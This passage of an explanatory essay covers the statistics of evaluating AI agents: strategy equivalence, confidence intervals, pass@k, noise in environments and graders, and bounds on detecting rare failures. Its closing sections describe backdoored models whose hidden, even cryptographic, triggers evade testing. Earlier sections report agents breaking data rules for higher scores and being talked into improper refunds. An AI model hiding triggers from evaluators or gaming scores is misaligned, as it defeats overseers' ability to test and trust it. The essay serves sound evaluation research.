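The reason is a theorem Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 in *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information*. Kuhn compared two ways of randomising in a game with several moves. A player with a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before the game and follows it, while a player with a behavioural strategy makes a separate random choice at each decision point. A player has perfect recall if they never forget anything they knew or did earlier in the game.

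The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states that if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that gives the same probability distribution over the endings of the game, whatever the other players do. Each ending of a game tree corresponds to one complete history. If we treat the agent as the player and the environment as its opponent, the two strategies therefore give the same distribution over histories in every environment.

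We can construct the behavioural strategy from the mixed one. For a history h and a possible action a,

b(a | h) = P(plans that fit h and choose a next) / P(plans that fit h),

where a plan fits h if it would have chosen all the actions that the agent took in h.

Keeper has a mixed strategy, with probability ½ on "always hasty" and ½ on "always careful". Before the first task, either plan is possible, so an agent matching Keeper's behavior should be hasty with probability ½. After the first task, only one plan fits what the agent did, so it should repeat its first choice with probability 1. Imitator does exactly this, so no run from a fresh start can distinguish the two agents, even if the evaluator adapts each task to the results so far.

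To tell Imitator and Keeper apart, the evaluator has to start from a different point. One option is to give a new instance a forged record of an earlier task on which it was hasty. Imitator will copy the record and be hasty every time, whereas Keeper will follow its own coin flip and be hasty half the time. Another option is to copy the instance just before its first task, as with the gambling machine. Two copies of Keeper will always agree, because its coin was flipped before the copying, but two copies of Imitator will disagree half the time. Copying after the first task won't separate the agents, because both have settled into a mode by then.

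The theorem fails without perfect recall. Suppose an agent has no stored coin and can't remember whether it has already done a task. It must then be hasty with the same probability q both times. To match Keeper, it would need q² = ½ and (1 − q)² = ½. The first equation gives q ≈ 0.71, which makes (1 − q)² about 0.09 instead of ½. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves in a more general setting that perfect recall is necessary for behavioural strategies to be as powerful as mixed ones.

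Agents built on language models often lose old material, because the software around them drops or summarises it when the history gets too long. If this removed the record of earlier tasks, Imitator would flip again, while Keeper would carry on as before if its result was still in the notes file. A tester could then tell them apart with a long enough run from a fresh start. A summary may also be wrong. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) extends the theorem to players who are unaware of some possible events, on the extra condition that such a player doesn't believe in events that never happened. An agent with a mistaken summary of its own work might well violate a condition of this sort.

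An agent that looks random may be following a deterministic rule. If it is hasty whenever the clock shows an even minute, an evaluator who starts tests at arbitrary times and ignores the clock will find it hasty in about 50% of runs. Repeated runs can show roughly how probable each history is under the test conditions, but not which rule produces it.

### How precise is a success rate?

Suppose an agent succeeds in 18 out of 20 independent runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a success rate p̂ from n runs:

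SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The standard error here is √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or about 6.7 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from 77% to 103%. The formula relies on a large number of runs, and 20 is too few when the rate is near 100%.

The Wilson interval works better. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate is at most 1.96 standard errors away, using the standard error that p itself implies:

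|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 70% to 97%. Its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in thirty to almost one in three. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the interval narrows to 85–93%.

These formulas assume that the runs are independent. If an evaluator tests ten instances of Keeper on ten tasks each, the 100 results come from only ten coin flips. Treating the results as independent gives a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. The correct figure is √(0.25/10), or about 16 points.

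The same problem arises when tasks share a source, such as a hundred clean-ups that all start from copies of the same ten servers. Miller recommends clustered standard errors. To compute one, you subtract the overall average from every result, add up the differences within each cluster, and square each cluster's total. You then sum the squares, divide by n², and take the square root. If five of the ten Keeper instances are hasty, each cluster's total is 5 or −5, and the standard error is √(250/10,000), which is again 16 points. On a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small, so the real ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

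Running each task several times also produces clusters. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from which tasks the evaluator happened to pick and a part that comes from the model's randomness on each task. With n tasks and K runs of each, in an example where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is

(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / n.

Going from one run per task to two reduces the variance by a third, and four runs reduce it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the 1/12 remains. Doubling the number of tasks always halves it. An evaluator who only wants the average score should therefore generally spend the budget on new tasks, if more are available. Repeated runs show whether the agent is consistent on the same task.

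Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. In an example with true-or-false questions whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving to temperature 0 turns every rate above one half into 1 and every rate below it into 0. This raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating each question can't reduce it. The evaluator would also be measuring a policy that nobody plans to use.

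Learning the whole distribution of an agent's actions takes far more data than learning one rate. If there are d possible actions, and we estimate each probability by its observed frequency in n runs, the average total variation distance from the true distribution is at most about ½√(d/n). To bring this down to ε, we need

n ≈ d/(4ε²).

For ε = 0.1, that is 50 runs for two actions and 25,000 for a thousand. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) gives the same growth rate, d/ε², and adds that with infinitely many possible outcomes, no fixed number of samples is enough for every distribution.

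Estimating the probabilities of whole histories takes far more runs than estimating those of single actions. With ten choices at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible histories, and the formula gives 2.5 million runs. For text, Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of only 20 tokens. In practice, an evaluator has to sort histories into a few categories, such as "deleted a backup" and "didn't delete a backup", and estimate the probability of each category, which loses any differences between histories in the same category.

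### "Can it?" and "Will it reliably?"

For an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs, the chance of at least one success in eight runs is

1 − 0.1⁸ ≈ 99.999999%,

and the chance of eight successes is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks, and both equal the ordinary success rate when k is 1. Coding benchmarks had used pass@k for some time before *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k.

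Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is the right measure when someone can check the attempts and use the best one, as a programmer can with automatic tests, or when an attacker can keep trying until something works. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which matters when a success can't make up for a failure. For example, a company that runs the disk agent every night wants to know the chance of getting through the week without losing a backup.

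If an agent succeeds in c out of n runs of a task, *τ-bench* gives these unbiased estimates:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For 18 successes in 20 runs, the estimate of pass^8 is C(18, 8)/C(20, 8), or about 35%. Raising the observed rate to the eighth power gives 43%, which is too high on average. Both estimates are very uncertain because the true success rate could be anywhere from 70% to 97%, which puts pass^8 anywhere from about 6% to 78%. Twenty runs are therefore far too few to show that an agent will succeed eight times in a row, although they can show that it is able to do the task.

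The average success rate doesn't determine pass^k, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others has a pass^8 of 50%. One that solves every task half the time has the same average, but its pass^8 is 0.4%. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o solved 61% of *τ-bench*'s retail tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight. If it had solved every task 61% of the time, the second figure would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some tasks much more consistently than others. The benchmark resets the customer database and repeats the same instructions for each attempt, but another language model plays the customer, so some of the inconsistency comes from the customer's messages.

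Both measures also assume independent runs. If success means being careful, Keeper succeeds on two tasks in a row 50% of the time within one instance, but only 25% of the time with two fresh instances. An evaluator who resets between runs would underestimate its chances of a perfect week and a disastrous week by the same amount.

### Measurements of run-to-run variation

The largest study so far is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and feed back the results) and tested each combination at two temperatures, one of them 0. Every setup attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each setup's best and worst scores over the ten identical passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points.

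Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, it lowered the average score on one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, which supports Miller's warning. It did delay when two runs of the same task first differed. For that model and scaffold, the median moved from the 5th token to the 56th, which is still very early in the run.

Bjarnason and colleagues followed two runs at temperature 0 on a task that required adding a method to a piece of code. The first 93 tokens were identical. The agent then planned to "search for" the relevant class in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

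To detect a difference of Δ between two agents whose scores each have standard deviation σ, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

passes through the benchmark. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With their median σ of 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 passes and a 1-point difference takes 36. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points after a single pass.

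The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it on every attempt was much larger than the spread in average scores. DeepSWE-preview on its own training scaffold solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. The agent can fairly be described as solving about half the tasks or about a sixth, depending on whether the user can retry.

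An average score can be steady even when the agent is erratic on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times through the same 32 test scenarios. The agent's overall quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 between runs. Yet on 16 of the scenarios, it passed in some runs and failed in others. It passed 15 every time and failed one every time. Averages over tasks, including pass^k, can hide changes in consistency, so *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses repeated runs to test each task separately for such changes.

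Three runs per task are usually too few to tell whether an agent fails every time or only some of the time. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, another scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, and a third scored 0.10 every time. *SaaS-Bench* suggests that the third model has a deterministic failure. That may be right, but a model with a one-in-three chance of doing well on each run would still do badly three times in a row about 30% of the time.

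In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), by contrast, studied a single task in depth, running six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The agent must improve a program that predicts whether flights will leave late. The score is the chance that the improved program ranks a random late flight above a random punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees.

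The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the averages of the best and worst pairings. In comparisons using three runs of each pairing, the worse one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

Three runs were still useful to someone who only wanted a good program, because picking the best of three on a separate set of flights raised the typical score by 0.0081. But picking the best run can also favour cheating. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the rules on data, for example by training on the labelled flights meant for evaluation, and the seven highest scores all came from these ten runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore rejected rule-breaking runs before choosing the best one.

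Repeating the scoring changed the results they checked by only about 0.0002, so almost none of the variation came from scoring. However, they used the models through hosted services, whose load and software can change at any time, and they could not tell how much of the variation came from those changes and how much from the agents' own choices.

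## Noise in the environment and in the scoring

Any evaluator who records only outcomes has the same difficulty as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, because a success rate mixes the agent's choices with the environment's responses.

Suppose the disk agent has to stop a database before it can clear the database's temporary files. It succeeds if it sends the right command and the server carries the command out. If the agent is right in 90% of runs and the server works in 80%, independently of each other, the success rate is

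0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

An agent that is right 90% of the time, on a server that works 80% of the time, has a 72% success rate. An agent that is right 80% of the time, on a server that works 90% of the time, has the same rate. If the evaluator records only successes and failures, no number of runs will separate the two cases. The difference matters because repairing the server would raise the first agent's score to 90% and the second's only to 80%.

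A record of the agent's commands lets an evaluator distinguish the agent's errors from the server's failures. If two agents each succeed in about 720 of 1,000 runs, but the first sends the right command about 900 times and the second about 800 times, the server's reliability is 720/900 = 80% for the first agent and 720/800 = 90% for the second. Without such a record, an evaluator can estimate the server's reliability by running a script that always sends the right command. The estimate will be too high if the agent tends to send its commands when the server is busy and the script does not.

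Agents can also make up for an unreliable environment. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task that succeeds with probability 0.8, fails with probability 0.1 and times out with probability 0.1. After a timeout, the agent tries again half the time and otherwise gives up. Its overall success rate P satisfies P = 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 × P, so P is about 84%. With the same probability of a timeout on each attempt, an agent that always tried again would succeed about 89% of the time, and one that never tried again would succeed 80% of the time.

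### Splitting the variation

Suppose the agent now has ten minutes to free as much space as it can, on a server whose speed varies. In a simulation, an environment seed fixes the server's random events and an agent seed fixes the agent's random choices. An evaluator who tries every combination of three agent seeds and three environment seeds might get these results, in gigabytes:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average |
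|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent seed 1 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| Agent seed 2 | 17 | 15 | 10 | 14 |
| Agent seed 3 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| Average | 18 | 14 | 10 | 14 |

The law of total variance splits the variance of a score Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | environment]) + E[Var(Y | environment)]

The first part, the variance of the column averages, is 10.67. The second, the average variance within a column, is 1.11. They add up to 11.78, the variance of all nine scores, so differences between environments account for about 91% of the variation. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses the law to separate noisy evaluation from real differences between agents, and notes that the split is exact.

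We can also group the scores by agent seed. The row averages have a variance of only 0.67, and the other 11.11 is within rows. The agent therefore seems to account for 1.11 when we group by environment and 0.67 when we group by agent seed. The difference of 0.44 is an interaction between agent and environment. For example, agent seed 1 does better in environment 1 and worse in environment 2 than its own average and the column averages would predict.

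An agent seed has a consistent effect across environments only if it fixes something lasting. Keeper's seed does this because it determines the single coin flip that decides Keeper's mode. When a seed fixes nothing lasting, the same random numbers are used for different choices once the environments differ, and most of the variation from the agent's randomness appears in the interaction between agent seed and environment.

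*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applies this method to agents trained by reinforcement learning, using training seeds, maps and repeated evaluations. Each source of variance has its own remedy: more training runs, more maps or more evaluations. If the evaluator tries K environments J times each, *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) shows that the variance of the average has the form

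σ²(between environments)/K + σ²(within environments)/(K × J).

If we treat the variances in the table as the true ones, three environments with three tries each give a variance of 10.67/3 + 1.11/9 = 3.68. The same number of runs spread over nine environments, with one try each, gives 11.78/9 = 1.31. As with the tasks in Miller's formula, repetition can reduce the variance only to a limit, which is 3.56 for three environments.

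### Paired comparison and replay

To compare two agents, an evaluator can run both on the same environment seeds and average the differences between their scores. If a slow server lowers both scores by the same amount, the effect cancels out. With the variances above, the difference between two single runs has a variance of 2 × 11.78 = 23.56 on separate seeds and 2 × 1.11 = 2.22 on a shared seed, so sharing seeds gives the same precision with about a tenth of the runs. The gain is smaller if a slow server lowers one agent's score more than the other's.

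A shared seed guarantees only the same sequence of random numbers. Suppose a simulated server uses the next number in the sequence to decide whether to accept each deletion, and the third number means "reject". An agent that deletes three temporary files fails on the third. An agent that first deletes an old log file fails on its second temporary file, and from then on the two agents may face different problems. The simulator can avoid this by drawing a separate number for each file in advance, so that both agents fail on the same file.

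Replay feeds the agent the environment's recorded responses from an earlier run. This removes all noise from the environment as long as the agent repeats the recorded actions. But if the recorded agent listed a folder and the new agent deletes it instead, the new agent receives a list of files that should no longer exist. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes how early differences of this kind compound into very different results.

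An evaluator can replay a run up to a particular decision and sample the agent's next action many times. These samples estimate the agent's action probabilities for that one history, but observing what happens after that action requires a live environment.

Replay also works when the actions are fixed and only the score is in doubt. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, used it to correct scores produced by a fault in the software that ran *τ-bench*'s customer-service tasks. The benchmark's scoring function works out what the database should look like after a task by resetting it and applying a reference solution, then leaves it in that state. The function returns the right score, but Chen's software then scored each run again, using the reference solution's database instead of the agent's. Replaying the recorded actions on a clean database cut the success rate over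 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's rate fell by between 24 and 34 percentage points, and a different agent came first. The benchmark's own software does not read the database a second time, so the fault does not affect it.

### Memory and time limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much an agent's score depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, under six resource settings with the same Claude model and scaffold. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the memory and processing power that the benchmark specifies and shut the task down as soon as it used more, while the loosest had no cap.

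The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a resource cap than under the strictest setting. Tripling the specified resources cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed, since most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut these failures by only another 1.6 points, yet the success rate rose by almost 4 points. With more memory, agents could use methods that had been impossible before. On one task, some models first install a large collection of statistics packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. Tight and generous limits therefore test somewhat different abilities.

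The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic notes that a few percentage points often separate the top models on such leaderboards, and concludes that leads of less than 3 points "deserve skepticism" unless the setups are documented and match. Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models.

A 6-point effect is as large as the biggest gap that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs of a benchmark. Repeating the test averages out this random variation, but not the effect of a memory limit, which shifts every repeat in the same direction.

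Time limits can matter even more. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) found that removing the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised success rates by roughly 5–10%. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) audited the same benchmark and published a repaired version. More than half of all failed runs on the repaired version ended in a timeout. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when agents had up to 32 times as long, which suggests that Codex had mainly made the model faster.

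Some runs that time out would have failed even with more time. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gave a longer budget to programs that had exceeded their resource limits, and only 27–40% of them were correct. Timeouts are also sometimes too rare to change the average score much. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit, with an average score of 20.7 against 33.2 for the others. If they had scored as well as the others, the overall average would have risen by only about half a point.

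Evaluators disagree about which failures to count against the agent. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs that an outside service interrupted, but scores runs in which the agent used up the memory. Gupta and colleagues count every failure, because leaving some out can inflate the score. In the 72% example, excluding the server's failures gives 90% and counting them gives 72%. Both figures are correct answers to different questions. Excluding failures is fair only if they are unrelated to what the agent does. A slow agent will run into more outages than a fast one, so excluding its interrupted runs mostly removes its long runs, which may also be its worst.

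Sometimes whole tasks are missing from the results. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI evaluated two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If a model scored 70% on those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### Changing websites and simulated users

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over half the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a test for web-browsing agents, changed within a year. Buchanan and colleagues found that 12 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had developed faults since its release because software packages, online services or web pages had changed. An evaluator can make a test repeatable by using saved copies of these resources, but the test then measures how well the agent handles an increasingly old version of the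 web.

In customer-service tests, another language model usually plays the customer. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tested it with seven different models as the customer. The agent's average score over 375 tasks ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. It attempted each task only once with each customer model, but a 15-point spread is more than chance would explain.

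The choice of simulated user may matter more than its randomness. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' security, varied the simulated user's temperature from 0 to 1. The overall pass rate stayed between 71.6% and 73.0%, though in one domain it varied by 15 points.

A simulated customer can also change the task without changing the score. The agent scored 0.947 on telephone-support tasks with each of two models that Jain and Sandhu used as customers, but one model followed its instructions in 74% of conversations and the other in 47%. The most common fault was giving information before the agent had asked for it. In successful runs, this saved the agent about one tool call on average, so it received full credit for less work. These percentages are uncertain because the language model that judged whether the customers had followed their instructions had also written the criteria.

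### Errors in grading

If a grader accepts 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures, an agent that truly succeeds 72% of the time will score

0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.05 ≈ 66%.

Regrading the same runs won't reveal mistakes that the grader makes every time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated their scoring and got almost the same results, which ruled out random grading errors but not consistent ones.

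Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, although its designers had reviewed and tested it extensively before release. The most common fault was a mismatch between the instructions and the grader. One task was to speed up a database query, and its grader failed any agent that changed even one byte of the database file, although the instructions had not forbidden this. On five tasks, pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50% after repairs, mainly to the grader. Across 19 agents, the full set of repairs changed scores by up to 12 points and rankings by up to three places, but the overall order stayed much the same.

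Graders can also give an agent credit it hasn't earned. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* gives the example of an agent that writes a program to search software for security flaws. The agent's own program has a bug and crashes. The grader checks only whether something crashed, so it credits the agent with finding a flaw.

### Different policies with the same score

Even with a perfect grader and a perfectly reliable environment, two very different agents can get the same score. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, put this in terms of identification. Let M(π) be a policy's score and φ(π) some property that the evaluator cares about, such as robustness. If there are two policies with M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂), the score does not identify the property. The evaluator then needs another measurement B, based on the agent's actions,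 such that

φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) ⇒ B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂).

In the first disk example, M is the space freed, φ is whether the agent ever deletes backups, and B could be the list of deleted files.

In one scenario, two customer-service agents both get satisfied ratings, but one asks questions and works out a solution while the other immediately offers a full refund. To tell them apart, Cherep and colleagues suggest varying the difficulty of the complaint, because an agent whose conversations are always the same length is probably following a script. They also describe a real case from robotics, in which walking controllers that follow a fixed rhythm and ignore their sensors do about as well on the usual benchmarks as trained ones. When researchers add noise to the sensors, the trained controllers get much worse and the simple ones keep working.

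Cherep and colleagues argue that adding more scores isn't enough, because two policies can tie on a whole list of scores and because somebody has to know about a property before they can score it. Their own definition has the second problem too, since it covers what makes a good test for a property φ but not which φ to test.

Gupta and colleagues track coding agents' progress by calculating, at each step of a run, what share of a known correct fix is still missing from the agent's code. If that share goes up, the agent has undone something useful. In about 154,000 runs, they found that model families with nearly equal success rates differed in how often they backtracked and in how they divided their effort between editing and testing.

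### What reading the logs adds

A log contains the agent's instructions, its actions, the environment's responses and, ideally, the grader's decision. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on *τ-bench*'s 50 airline tasks. They first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or on which more capable agents did worse. They then used two language models to judge from the logs of failed runs whether each failure was the agent's fault, and checked each task by hand.

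Reviewers of an airline customer-service benchmark concluded that 25 of its 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 (the chance of succeeding on all five of five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

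Those two figures imply that the average pass^5 on the faulty tasks was only

(50 × 20.8% − 25 × 40.0%)/25 = 1.6%,

which is about what we would expect if the agents could hardly ever pass them by doing the right thing. But the search was partly guided by low success rates, and removing tasks that agents fail will raise the average even if some of those tasks are just hard. The 40% is probably closer to the truth than the 20.8%, but it comes from a different and possibly easier test.

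The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to give inappropriate refunds, credits or upgrades about four times as often. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but a difference of that size would matter to an airline.

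Readers of the same logs often disagree. Of the 25 tasks the researchers listed as faulty, GPT-5 found 23 but also flagged 12 others not on the list, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged 9 others. A separate team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand and agreed with the researchers on 41. For faults caused by changes in the outside world, Buchanan and colleagues found that cheaper language models agreed so poorly that it was better to rerun the reference solution and see whether it still passed.

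Logs can also be incomplete. The model's provider may add instructions that the evaluator never sees, and some changes are never logged. The evaluator can read any reasoning the agent writes down, but Cherep and colleagues cite evidence that a model's plausible explanation of its output may not match how the model produced it.

A pattern in the logs doesn't show what caused a success. If agents that test their code succeed more often, the testing may have helped, or agents may test more often on easier tasks. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against making causal claims without an experiment. An evaluator could, for example, disable the testing tool in a random half of the runs and compare the success rates.

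## Rare behaviour and the number of tests

Logs contain only what an agent did while someone was recording it. If the disk agent deletes a backup in one run out of a thousand, an evaluator who reads a hundred logs will probably not see it.

### What a clean record shows

If a behaviour appears with probability ε in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that m tests all miss it is

(1 − ε)ᵐ ≈ e^(−mε).

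To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, an evaluator needs about ln(20)/ε independent tests, or roughly 3/ε, where ε is the probability that the behaviour appears in any one test. For ε = 0.001, that is about 3,000 tests. The behaviour takes 1,000 tests to appear on average, but an evaluator who stops after 1,000 has a 37% chance of not seeing it.

Now suppose that the disk agent completes 300 runs without deleting a backup. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

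1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

So the evaluator can't rule out a failure rate of just under 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 lost backups in a million deployed runs. To show with the same confidence that the agent fails at most once in a million runs, he would need about three million runs without a failure.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were 1% or higher, at most one evaluator in twenty would see no failures in this many tests. It is not the probability that the rate is below 1%, which also depends on how much the evaluator had reason to trust the agent before testing.

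Published evaluations are often not much larger than this. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model produced no cases of the targeted misbehaviour. The upper bound on its rate is about 0.11%, or 1,100 cases per million runs.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and that the test conditions resemble those of actual use. Three hundred clean runs from a single instance of Keeper count as only one observation, because the instance flips its coin only once.

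### Triggers that are rarer in testing than in use

Srivastava's preprint of February 2026 examines what happens when testing does not resemble use. A trigger is a condition under which the agent behaves differently. Suppose it is present in a fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of deployment inputs. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers, where its average loss differs by L. He proves that, however the evaluator estimates deployment risk from m independent tests, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

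(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The two models' risks differ by δL, so an estimate closer to the wrong model's risk is off by at least δL/2. As long as no trigger appears, both models produce the same record, so the total variation distance between their records is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. Even the best test therefore picks the wrong model with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ/2. Multiplying this probability by the minimum error of δL/2 gives the bound.

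With δ = 0.5, L = 1, ε = 0.001 and m = 100, the expected error is at least

0.125 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.11

on a scale from 0 to 1. The true position is worse. An evaluator who sees no trigger can do no better than guess a risk about 0.24 above the safe model's, and his expected error is then 0.24 whichever model he has. It would take more than 2,500 tests to bring the bound below 0.01.

The bound assumes that the tests are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is roughly true if the evaluator samples tasks from a benchmark and resets everything properly. It also assumes that the trigger is more common in use than in testing, which is realistic. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. In the earlier example, 40% of the disk agent's real sessions start from hasty notes, but none of the tests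 do. This gives ε = 0, δ = 0.4 and L = 0.3, so the bound is 0.03 no matter how many tests the evaluator runs.

The assumption that the two models behave identically without a trigger is much stronger. A trained agent that is careless in some situations may well be slightly careless in others, which an evaluator could notice. Srivastava also assumes that a single trigger would reveal the unsafe model, but detection is often harder. A hasty disk agent, for example, leaves the backup alone seven times out of ten, so a single test would usually miss the problem. His extension to less obvious triggers still assumes identical behaviour everywhere else. He acknowledges that his models are worst cases and that the theorems do not show that typical trained models contain such triggers.

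### Choosing each test in the light of the last

An evaluator who can choose the tests could simply drive the car in snow. For evaluators who choose each test after seeing the earlier results, Srivastava proves a different lower bound:

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

To get it, he places the triggers at random. Each possible input is assigned a random number between 0 and 1, and is a trigger if its number is below ε. Earlier tests give no information about the numbers of untested inputs, so each new test has probability ε of hitting a trigger, however the evaluator chooses it. The chance that at least one of m tests hits a trigger is therefore at most mε.

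But each deployed input also has probability ε of being a trigger, so δ equals ε when we average over all placements of the triggers. The harm at stake is then only εL. With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and m = 100, the bound is about 0.0002, compared with 0.11 for the evaluator who couldn't choose. An evaluator who ran no tests and always reported the safe model's risk would be off by only 0.001 on average.

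δ can still be large for a particular placement of the triggers. If a company gives its agent the same input every day, that input is a trigger in one placement out of a thousand, and in those placements δ is 1. But an evaluator who knew about this input could test it directly. For δ to be large while the evaluator cannot find the triggers, deployment has to involve information that the evaluator lacks.

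### Triggers that only a key-holder can find

Srivastava uses cryptography to provide that information. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and a trapdoor is a secret that makes reversing it easy. In his construction, each input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves when f(π) = x, where f is a one-way function with a trapdoor. If each part is 128 bits long, a random input is a trigger with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Whoever runs the deployment knows the trapdoor and attaches a matching π to every x, so δ is 1. Srivastava concludes that an evaluator with realistic computing power can distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one only negligibly better than by flipping a coin.

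This result needs several things to be true:

- **Trapdoor one-way functions exist.** Cryptographers generally believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- **The evaluator can't compute f, even forwards.** Otherwise he could pick any π, compute x = f(π) and test the pair. The condition is plausible if the check exists only inside the model's weights, but it fails if f is available to anyone who asks.
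- **Somebody marks the deployment inputs.** People who want disk space freed do not attach cryptographic codes to their requests, so the result is about sabotage and not about accidental failures.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied sabotage by whoever trains the model. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get whatever decision it wants by changing a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount.

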